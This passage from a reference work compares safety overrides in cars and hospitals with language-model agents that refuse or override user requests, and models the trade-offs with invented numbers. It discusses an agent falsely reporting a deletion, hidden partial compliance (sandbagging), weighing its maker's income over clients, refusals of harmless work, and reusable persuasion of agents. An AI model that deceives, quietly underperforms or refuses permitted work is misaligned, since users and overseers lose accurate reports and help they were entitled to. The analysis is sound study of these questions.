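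Westefeld and Phillips compared what owners of 1975 cars reported about three seat-belt systems. Some cars had an interlock. Others, sold only for a short time, had the interlock disconnected but kept a light and buzzer that stayed on until the driver sat down and buckled up. Later in the year, cars came with a reminder that stopped after four to eight seconds.

| System in the car when delivered | Disabled | Tricked | Drivers who usually wore a belt |
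|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 36% | 12% | 50% |
| Continuous light and buzzer | 20% | 16% | 70% |
| Light and buzzer for 4–8 seconds | 4% | 4% | 33% |
| No warning system | – | – | 24% |

The continuous reminder never stopped anyone from driving, yet its owners wore belts more often than owners of cars with an interlock. Owners were not randomly assigned a system, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Roadside observations of some of the same drivers also found higher belt use with the reminder (65%) than with the interlock (50%).

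Hardly anyone bypassed the short reminder, but it increased belt use the least. In a separate test with rental cars in Phoenix, also described by the Transportation Research Board, 13.1% of drivers with an eight-second reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without one. A low bypass rate can therefore mean that users accept a machine's interventions, or that the interventions are too weak to be worth avoiding.

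Congress relaxed the ban in 2012. Under *49 U.S.C. § 30124*, regulators still may not require interlocks, but carmakers may use them to meet a standard. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a newer design that locks the gearshift instead of the starter, so a driver could warm up the engine unbelted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, tested it on 32 volunteers who had recently been caught driving unbelted and concluded it could increase belt use.

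### A nearly hard stop on a prescription

The interlock mainly protected the person who bypassed it. In hospitals, the clinician decides whether to get around a warning, and the patient bears the consequences. Most warnings about drug combinations are easy to dismiss, and AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) notes that clinicians ignore many of them, especially those that seem unimportant. (Hospital researchers call this "overriding" the alert, which reverses the roles: in the terms used so far, the alert overrides the clinician, who then bypasses it.)

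Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that was much harder to dismiss. It appeared when a clinician ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the new alert or to the usual practice. The usual practice was a call from a pharmacist, according to *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), a blog post critical of computerized ordering that quotes the trial's results.

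The desired response to an alert was to go at least ten minutes without reordering the drug. Clinicians did so after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the nearly hard stop, and after 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The nearly hard stop therefore prevented many more risky combinations, at least for ten minutes, although clinicians still reordered the drug after 83 of its alerts.

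The university's review board ended the trial after about six months. Penn Medicine reports that four patients in the hard-stop group did not receive one of the drugs when they needed it, though none were harmed. The delays lasted up to three days, according to *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* in the International Business Times.

The trial's main measure could not reveal this problem, because it counted a dropped order as a success even if the patient needed the drug. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders without the hard stop. The hard stop therefore stopped about 85 more, and there were four known delays, or roughly one for every 21 additional orders stopped.

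Whether the alert was worth the delays depends on how many serious bleeds it prevented. Suppose the other 81 patients lost nothing by not getting the combination. If a delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the alert does more good than harm when each of those 81 orders had more than about a 5% chance of causing a bleed. If a delay is only a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. The board could identify the four patients who had waited, but nobody could identify a patient whom the alert had saved from bleeding.

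For the patients who urgently needed both drugs, a quick bypass would have made treatment safer. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) also tested a softer alert, which clinicians had to answer before they could continue. That trial covered a different combination, warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers, so it doesn't show how much of the hard stop's effect a softer version would have kept. Softer alerts can still help. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, most of them of alerts that interrupted the clinician, and almost all reported better prescribing.

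### Barcodes on the medicine cart

Many hospitals ask nurses to scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. The computer then checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, identified 15 types of workaround to this check and 31 causes. Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts. Others scanned several patients' medicines in advance and carried them around together.

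To find these workarounds, the researchers watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, joined a hospital's analysis of how its process could fail, and examined logs of dismissed warnings. The logs alone would not have shown some of the most serious cases. The computer can record a dismissed warning, but a scan of a barcode on a cart looks the same as a scan of the patient's wristband. The record then shows a check that never took place, and the nurse may give the dose to the wrong patient.

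Many of the causes were practical. Some patients and medicines had no barcode, and some packages had several barcodes or a label covering the code. A nurse might also have to wake a patient to scan the wristband before giving an intravenous drug. Copying the barcode avoids this trouble on later scans, much as unplugging the interlock did for later starts.

Koppel and colleagues recommended making the official procedure easier than the workaround, but they did not test a redesign. They described the possible consequences of each workaround without measuring how many errors it caused. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* presents the plan for a later Dutch study of that link. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review, found that missing or unusable barcodes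 and a poor fit with nurses' work still undermined the benefits of barcode systems.

The bookkeeper could create the same kind of false record. Suppose the agent asks before every deletion whether a backup exists. After answering "yes" many times, the bookkeeper adds a standing instruction to assume that everything in the office has a backup. That may be true of the invoices but not of next month's payroll files. The agent will delete those files too, and its log will show that the user had confirmed a backup.

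### Lane systems that drivers leave on

A lane-departure warning beeps, or vibrates the steering wheel or seat, when a car drifts out of its lane without signalling. Lane-departure prevention also steers or brakes gently to bring the car back. Drivers can turn off either system, in many cars with a single button.

Early lane departure warnings annoyed drivers, partly because they also went off when someone changed lanes without signalling. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* reported that only a third of the Hondas checked at dealerships had the warning turned on, though all but one had forward collision warning on. A 2016 study of cars from nine manufacturers found lane systems turned on in 51% of them. By 2023, the figure was 87% in a check of 2,384 vehicles from six manufacturers, ranging from 56% to 99% by manufacturer (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024, *Drivers'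 use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*).

Part of the increase came from the makeup of the newer sample, about two thirds of which was Mazdas and Volvos, whose owners usually leave the systems on. But use also rose within each of three makes, Ford, Honda and Volvo, and it was close to 100% for Mazda in both samples.

Several design changes could explain this. Systems that drivers had to turn off through a settings menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button. Systems that could steer were 54% more likely to be on than those that only warned, although only 22 cars had warning-only systems. In the 2016 study, vibrating warnings were 16% more likely to be on than audible ones. Lane systems that intervened earlier and prevented more drifts also tended to stay on. These are observational comparisons between different cars, so they can't separate each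 feature's effect from the effects of everything else a manufacturer did.

Some Mazdas had a button that turned the system off for one trip, after which it came back on. None of these 254 cars had the system permanently off. However, Cox and colleagues couldn't see how often drivers pressed the button, and only 1% of the Mazdas with an ordinary on-off button had the system off. The temporary button was therefore compatible with high use, but there is no evidence that it caused the high use.

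Switching the systems off seems to have reduced their benefit. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* reports that cars with lane-departure warning had 11% fewer crashes of the relevant types and 21% fewer with injuries. Jessica Cicchino, who did the analysis, estimated that the reductions would have matched the larger ones in earlier studies if drivers had always left the warning on. In a separate set of 631 lane-drift crashes, 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated, so a warning would have done little for them. Systems that steer have somewhat larger safety benefits than those that only warn, so this redesign seems to have made the systems both more effective and more acceptable.

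Audible speed warnings haven't achieved that. They reduce speeding, but Cox and colleagues found them turned on in only 14% of the cars that had them. Of the cars with some form of speed warning, 70% had at least the visual one on. At least one manufacturer seems to deliver its cars with the warnings off, so the low figure reflects factory settings as well as drivers' dislike of the noise.

### What carries over to language-model agents

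The agent in the model raises false alarms too. At a 20% risk, most of its overrides are mistaken, so a bookkeeper has good reason to look for a way around them. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that doctors who see too many alerts may dismiss the important ones as well. The bookkeeper could rule out the correct overrides along with the mistaken ones by giving the agent a single standing order never to question a deletion.

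The longer a bypass lasts, the more protection it removes. Suppose the agent would have overridden ten more requests like the invoice deletion over the next year. Each override is worth 1 unit more on average than obeying, so talking the agent out of one loses an average of 1 unit, while a permanent bypass loses 10. A one-time exception, like Mazda's button, limits the loss to a single request, but it works only if it is easy enough to use that users don't prefer a permanent bypass.

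Hiding a bypass in a menu may keep people from using it on impulse, as seems to have happened with lane systems. But if the agent interrupts users every day, even a difficult bypass soon saves them more effort than it takes, as it did for people who drove a lot. Users have less to gain from a bypass if the agent interrupts less often. A difficult bypass can also do harm when the user has an urgent and legitimate need, as the drug trial showed.

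The benefit of an agent's override is usually hard to see, like that of a seat belt on a trip without a crash. Drivers can at least feel a lane-keeping system pull the car back. The bookkeeper's agent can show the user what it noticed by listing the invoices that the tax office might still want.

The bigger difference is that a user can give an agent a reason, and the agent can make an exception for that one case. A driver couldn't explain to the interlock that the car was only going to the end of the driveway, and a nurse can't tell a scanner that the patient is asleep. An alert that could take reasons into account might have spared the four patients in the drug trial days of delay. But words also make an agent easy to trick. Drivers had to pull a plug or rearrange a belt in each car to get past the interlock, whereas a sentence that persuades one agent can work for anyone who copies it.

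The other big difference is that a bookkeeper who dislikes an AI agent can switch to a competing model. Every new American car in 1974 had an interlock, and clinicians and nurses had to use their hospital's system, so people who disliked these machines could do little except bypass them or complain. The share of drivers who disabled the interlock is therefore a poor estimate of how many users will bypass an agent.

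Companies that fear losing users can remove unpopular overrides or improve them. Carmakers were free to design their own lane systems, and many moved from beeps to vibration and gentle steering. But car buyers choose a whole car and rarely see the lane system as a reason to pick another, while a user whose agent has just refused a request may care about little besides the refusal at that moment.

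## Setting an override rule when the user can respond

The value of an override depends on whether the user retries, loses trust or leaves. The formula below combines these effects. It is an illustration made for this reference, and nobody has fitted it to data.

### A threshold that allows for the user's response

Suppose the agent overrides a request. If the request was harmful, it goes ahead anyway with probability r, through a retry or some other route, and the harm H happens after all. If the request was harmless, it goes ahead anyway with probability s, and the user still gets the benefit B. In both cases the override costs K, which is the user's extra effort plus the future value lost through lower trust or departure. On average, overriding is worth

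(1 − p)sB − prH − K.

Obeying is worth (1 − p)B − pH, as in the one-shot model. Subtracting this from the value of overriding gives the gain from an override:

p(1 − r)H − (1 − p)(1 − s)B − K.

The first term is the harm that the override really prevents, and the second is the benefit that the user really loses. The agent should override when the gain is positive, or

p(1 − r)H > (1 − p)(1 − s)B + K.

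Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p > ((1 − s)B + K)/((1 − r)H + (1 − s)B).

When r, s and K are all zero, this is the one-shot threshold B/(B + H). The derivation assumes that a harmful request does the same harm by whichever route it is carried out. If the other route does harm H′ instead, H − rH′ replaces (1 − r)H.

The table applies the formula to the invoices, with B = 1, H = 9 and a 20% chance of harm.

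| Case | r | s | K | Threshold | Gain from overriding at p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Harm often goes ahead anyway, and users are annoyed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.40 |
| Half of all requests go ahead anyway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Harmless requests recover easily | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.28 |

In the second row, half of the bookkeepers who will need invoices from their folders delete the folders by hand. Those with useless folders don't, so they lose the whole benefit. A K of 0.5 could consist of 0.12 units of effort plus 0.38 units from a 20-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing future requests worth 1.9 units. The threshold rises to 1.5/5.5, or 0.27, so an agent that sees a 20% risk should now delete the folder. Neither change alone would raise the threshold above 0.20, since it is 0.18 with r at 0.5 and K at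 zero, and 0.15 with K at 0.5 and r at zero.

In the third row, users undo harmful and harmless overrides equally often, so the threshold stays at 0.10. The gain falls by half, as in the earlier example of a hundred requests, and a K of 0.5 would now cancel it.

The last row describes a good appeals process. Most bookkeepers with harmless requests can point the agent to copies on a shared drive, but most of those with harmful requests can't. The threshold falls to 0.2/7.4, or about 0.03, and the override is worth more than in the one-shot model because appeals reverse most mistaken overrides.

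### Why repetition can argue for more overrides or fewer

If K is zero, the threshold is easier to read as odds. The agent should override when

p/(1 − p) > (B/H) × (1 − s)/(1 − r).

In the one-shot model, the agent should override only if the odds of harm exceed 1 to 9. When users can respond, that threshold rises if harmful requests get through after an override more often than harmless ones, and falls if harmless requests get through more often. Whether the agent should override more or less therefore depends on which users eventually get their way, not only on how many do.

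A positive K always raises the threshold. Once K reaches (1 − r)H, no override has a net benefit, because even an agent that is certain of harm prevents only (1 − r)H on average. With H at 9 and r at 0.5, this limit is 4.5. If nine in ten harmful requests go ahead anyway, so that r is 0.9, the limit falls to 0.9, and even moderate annoyance from the user makes every override a net loss.

K can also be negative. A user who sees that the agent was right may trust it more, as people did when they read about robots that refused obviously dangerous orders. If the average override adds 0.2 units of future value in this way, K is −0.2, and the one-shot threshold of 0.10 falls to 0.08.

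K also changes when the agent changes its policy. With the threshold at 0.03, the agent would also stop requests that have a 5% chance of doing harm, and 19 in 20 of those overrides would be mistaken. Each override would gain 0.05 × 7.2 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.17 units, so it is worthwhile only if the appeal takes less than 0.17 units of the user's effort. Users may also lose patience as interruptions become more frequent, so an agent with such a low threshold needs appeals that take seconds.

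### Whose costs count

One could object that including K in the formula lets a company excuse harm by pointing to the customers it would otherwise lose. Whether this objection holds depends on whose losses K includes.

Suppose an override raises the chance that the bookkeeper leaves by 20 points. The bookkeeper has a good replacement, so leaving would mean a loss of only 0.38 units, or about 0.08 on average. Adding 0.12 units of effort brings the bookkeeper's K to 0.2. If no overridden requests go ahead anyway, the threshold is 0.12 and the agent should keep the folder. Including the provider's losses changes the decision, even though nothing about the invoices has changed. If the bookkeeper would have paid 6 units in future fees, the provider loses 1.2 on average. K becomes 1.4 and the threshold rises to 0.24, so the agent should delete the folder.

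The provider's lost fees shouldn't count in the same way as the other losses, because the bookkeeper either pays that money to a competitor or keeps it. An agent that includes the lost fees in its decision is risking someone else's records to protect its maker's income.

A developer could reply that users who leave a careful agent may end up with a careless one. That would harm users and the people their requests affect, and the calculation should include that harm. But if the agent deletes the folder to keep the bookkeeper as a user, hoping to protect them from ten similar deletions later, it will have the same reason to obey each of those later requests, and it will never protect anyone. The argument works only if some later requests are dangerous enough that the agent would override them despite the risk of losing the user. A company can check its motives by asking whether it would still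 drop the override if every lost user went to an equally careful competitor.

The problem is different if the folder holds the only copies of clients' records, because the 9 units of harm then fall on the clients. The bookkeeper gains 0.8 units on average from the deletion and nothing from the override, so each override gives the bookkeeper a reason to leave. The clients didn't choose the agent and can't switch to another one. An agent that learned only from its users' reactions would therefore learn to stop protecting other people. Users can also accept a risk to their own files, but not on a client's behalf.

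Developers' published rules distinguish some of these interests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, asks Claude to weigh legal, financial and reputational harm to the company, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight in how it informs, advises or helps people. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, lists harm to users and others separately from legal and reputational harm to OpenAI.

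### A fixed public rule or case-by-case judgement

The agent's policy affects r, s and K. Suppose its developer publishes a rule that the agent never permanently deletes financial records less than seven years old. Bookkeepers who know the rule don't waste time arguing, and they don't mistake the agent's refusal for an error. But the agent can't make an exception for a bookkeeper who truthfully says their accountant has copies. An agent that uses its judgement can, though it may also believe a bookkeeper who says this when it isn't true. The numbers below are invented to show what the choice depends on.

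| Policy | r | s | K | Gain at p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Judgement, false explanations often fail | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| Judgement, false explanations often work | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.36 |

With these values of s and K, judgement is better when r is below 0.40. Developers can therefore use judgement more safely where the agent can check what users tell it. The fixed rule also applies to folders with a risk well below 20%, and it does worse there than in the table.

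Anthropic uses both rules and judgement. It writes in *Claude's new constitution* that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, and it keeps them for a few high-stakes behaviours that it calls hard constraints. Otherwise it prefers judgement, because a model can apply a rule badly in a situation that the rule's writers didn't foresee. In 2025, OpenAI instead told its models to obey users and developers except in specific categories of request. It argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that models shouldn't decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society.

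In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) model one long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows everything that happened before. If the opponents think there is even a small chance that the long-lived player always follows a certain policy, a patient player can do almost as well as if it had publicly committed to that policy in advance.

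The proof depends on how quickly the opponents learn. Suppose users give a 1% chance to the possibility that an agent never gives in on a certain kind of request, and that they think it worth arguing only if the chance of another refusal is below 95%. Each time a user argues and fails, Bayes' rule divides the 1% by the probability that users had given to a refusal. That probability was below 0.95, so their belief grows by more than 5% of its current value. It can't exceed 100%, so the number of failed attempts is at most

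ln(0.01)/ln(0.95) ≈ 90.

After that, users stop arguing, no matter how many there are. For an agent with millions of users, a much lower r is well worth 90 arguments.

The theorem assumes that every user knows how earlier attempts ended. Most conversations with an agent are private, and people tend to publicise the attempts that worked. A single known lapse proves that the agent sometimes gives in, and users may start testing again whenever a company releases a new model. In a 1992 paper, Fudenberg and Levine extended the result to players whose behaviour others observe imperfectly. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that when observation is imperfect in this way, a player who is only imitating a committed one can't keep a reputation for commitment forever.

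Concern for reputation can also make an agent less protective. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, describe a mechanic who knows whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine. Customers can't tell, and they fear that the mechanic is the kind who replaces every engine. An honest mechanic who has recently replaced several engines may therefore give the next car a tune-up when it needs a new engine, to avoid looking like that kind. Customers foresee this and stay away.

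Users can't easily tell whether an override was justified, so an agent that has recently overridden several requests might obey a harmful request to avoid looking like it refuses everything. Publishing the rule reduces this problem because users can check whether an override followed the rule, even if they never learn whether it prevented harm. For example, if the rule depends on invoice dates, a bookkeeper can check them without waiting to hear from the tax office.

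### Declining openly or substituting something else

Suppose the agent moves the invoices to the backup drive, which makes the office computer as tidy as deleting them would. If it tells the bookkeeper about the move, the override might cause annoyance of K = 0.1, and one bookkeeper in ten might delete the backup anyway. The bookkeeper gets the benefit B either way, so s is 1. The gain over obeying is 0.2 × 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 = 1.52.

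If the agent instead reports that it has deleted the folder, nobody deletes the backup or gets annoyed, so at first the gain is 1.8. But the bookkeeper may find the folder later. If that ends the relationship, at a loss of 1.9 units, the expected gain is 1.8 − 1.9d, where d is the chance of discovery. The lie does worse than the truth once d is above about 15%. This calculation leaves out other users who hear about the lie and stop believing their own agents' reports, and the harm of a false record, for instance if the bookkeeper has promised a client that the old files are gone.

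Anthropic and OpenAI don't make honesty depend on the chance of getting caught. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to quietly water down a task, and calls doing so deceptive sandbagging. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi considers this a good rule for people too.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compares the two versions and quotes a passage about models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. OpenAI considers such a model a threat to people's control over their own decisions. A model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. OpenAI also forbids its models from getting around a restriction indirectly or by delegating the forbidden step to another agent.

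Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes how OpenAI applies this to agents. Before booking a business trip to London, the agent proposes limits, such as a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and must then stay within them even if exceeding them would serve the user. In another example, a user wants a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means possible, but the airline makes exceptions only for the bereaved. The agent may not invent a death in the family, so it must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

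By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper's agent should propose moving the folder to the backup drive before doing it. The move is easy to reverse, but the bookkeeper told the agent to delete the folder.

One of OpenAI's examples resembles the case of the bookkeeper's office. A user has authorised an agent to pay a supplier's recurring invoices of up to $5,000 without asking, and one month the supplier's bank details change. The agent should stop the payment and ask. Clubic notes that fraudsters who pose as suppliers often begin by requesting such a change. A phone call to the real supplier usually establishes whether the change is genuine, so nearly all honest payments go ahead soon afterwards and few fraudulent ones do. If s is 0.95, r is 0.05 and K is 0.05, with the same B and H as before, the threshold is 0.1/8.6, so the agent should pause even if the chance of fraud is only a little over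 1%.

In its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, Microsoft also ranks human control above finishing a task and wants its models to fail openly rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as its Model Spec describes, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

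The companies differ more on what should happen when the user insists. thezvi sums up OpenAI's position as warning people about a mistake but letting them make it. An agent that follows this advice deliberately sets r close to 1 for requests outside the categories that require refusal. Its warning prevents harm only if the user changes their mind, but the user loses almost nothing if the warning is mistaken. Anthropic lets Claude remain a conscientious objector, which keeps r lower but leaves more users without help on harmless requests. Warning the user and then obeying is easier to defend when the invoices are the bookkeeper's own than when they belong to a client.

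### Partial help and explanations

An agent that declines a request can simply refuse, explain why, offer something else or do part of the job. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared such replies in *Let Them Down Easy!*, an experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant saw four simulated chatbots and read two questions for each. They imagined asking one question for a harmless purpose and the other for a harmful one. For example, they might imagine asking how vaccines work as a medical student or as someone writing a speech against vaccines.

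For some participants, the chatbots fully answered the questions with harmless purposes and declined those with harmful ones. For others, the chatbots did the reverse. Each participant saw four kinds of refusal, one from each chatbot. In one of these, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, the chatbot gave a deliberately vague or incomplete answer without saying that it was withholding anything. Participants rated every reply from 1 to 7, producing 3,840 sets of ratings. The averages below are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

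| Reply | Would use the chatbot again | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.28 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 3.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with a related offer | 3.24 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Bare refusal | 2.51 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

A bare refusal lowered participants' willingness to use the chatbot again by about 3 points. Giving a reason recovered about a quarter of that loss, and partial compliance recovered nearly 60%. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance because it was the kind of refusal participants liked best, whatever their purpose.

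The recommendation conflicts with Anthropic's rule against sandbagging, since this kind of partial compliance hides the refusal. Participants still rated it about as transparent as a refusal with a reason. They were apparently judging how open the reply seemed, and they had no later chance to discover what it left out. The experiment therefore measured how appealing silent substitution is at first, but not the harm done when users discover it. A bookkeeper who asks for a deletion and gets a vague paragraph about record-keeping would notice the substitution much sooner.

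None of the replies gave partial help while openly saying it was partial. The closest was the refusal with a related offer, which did much worse than partial help but also gave people less of what they had asked for. The 1-point gap in willingness to use the chatbot again could come from the stated refusal, the missing content or both.

An agent can often do part of a job and tell the user what it left undone. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent deletes the invoices that are more than ten years old, keeps the rest and lists what it kept. If the whole folder was useless, the bookkeeper still gets, say, 70% of the benefit. A mistaken override then loses only 0.3 units, and with r, s and K at zero the threshold falls from 0.10 to 0.3/9.3, or about 0.03. The gain at a 20% risk rises from 1 to 1.56. This works only if the old invoices are safe to delete, so the agent needs to know what makes the others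 risky.

An explanation can change r and s as well as K. If the agent says it would delete the folder after seeing another copy, more bookkeepers who have one will provide it, and s rises. But r can rise too if the agent can't check what bookkeepers tell it, so Anthropic's permission for Claude not to give its reasons makes more sense in those cases. Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that an explanation may also do little to lower K if refusals are frequent.

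Another reason the ratings in *Let Them Down Easy!* are a poor measure of K is that the purpose participants imagined had almost no effect on their willingness to use the chatbot again. Participants who imagined a harmful purpose also liked full answers best. A company that estimated K from such ratings would count a fraudster's frustration as heavily as an honest customer's.

The questions and replies were also all harmless. Few people would see a good reason to refuse to explain how vaccines work, so the study probably exaggerates how much people dislike refusals of risky requests. Zheng and colleagues also couldn't confirm that participants stayed in the roles they were playing.

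Participants' willingness to return was most closely linked to how well they thought the reply matched expectations about what a chatbot should share. If expectations cause the difference, a company could reduce K by publishing its rules before users run into them. But participants gave both ratings after reading the reply, so disliking it may have lowered both.

Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models seldom used partial compliance. Reward models, which score replies during training, often scored it lowest among the kinds of refusal. Zheng and colleagues see this as a gap between training and what users want. But the low scores are useful to a developer that wants its agents to refuse openly, because training on them discourages hidden refusals.

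### Remembering earlier refusals

Suppose that every bookkeeper retries once and succeeds as often as the story writers in Deshmukh and colleagues' data. Those writers succeeded 28% of the time when the agent had no memory of refusing and 7% when it did. Assume also that these rates are the same for harmful and harmless deletions. If retrying takes no effort, the threshold stays at 0.10 with or without memory. Memory raises the gain from an override from 0.72 to 0.93 units because fewer harmful deletions get through.

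The agent gains more if it reconsiders when the user gives evidence but not when the user only repeats the request. If 7% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones go ahead after the second message, the gain is 0.2 × 0.93 × 9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.27 units.

The agent's memory also matters. If it stores the fact that the accountant keeps copies of all invoices, the bookkeeper doesn't have to explain this every month, so K falls. If it stores only that the bookkeeper once tried to delete something risky, it may be too suspicious of later requests, especially if the first override was mistaken. thezvi reports that under OpenAI's new guidance, models should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of the current request.

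Some users want an agent to hold them to an earlier decision. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has told the agent not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. The agent should ask whether they want to make an exception and order the cake if they do. When the same user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking. The agent should follow the later instruction as long as the user knows they are overruling the earlier one.

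thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more tightly than this, at least by making an exception considerably harder to get. Someone who wants the cake badly enough to ask for it will probably confirm. On the other hand, the later decision may rest on better information. A bookkeeper who said in January that the agent must never delete recent invoices may learn in June that the accountant has copies, and shouldn't have to fight the agent over an outdated order.

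A waiting period would suit some of these users. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to wait 24 hours before deleting any recent invoices. If 95% of the harmless deletions and 60% of the harmful ones still go ahead the next day, and the wait adds 0.05 units of inconvenience, the threshold is 0.1/3.65, or about 0.03. At a 20% risk, the delay gains 0.63 units, even though most of the harmful deletions still happen. A waiting period would be a bad rule for urgent work, as the delays in the Philadelphia drug trial showed.
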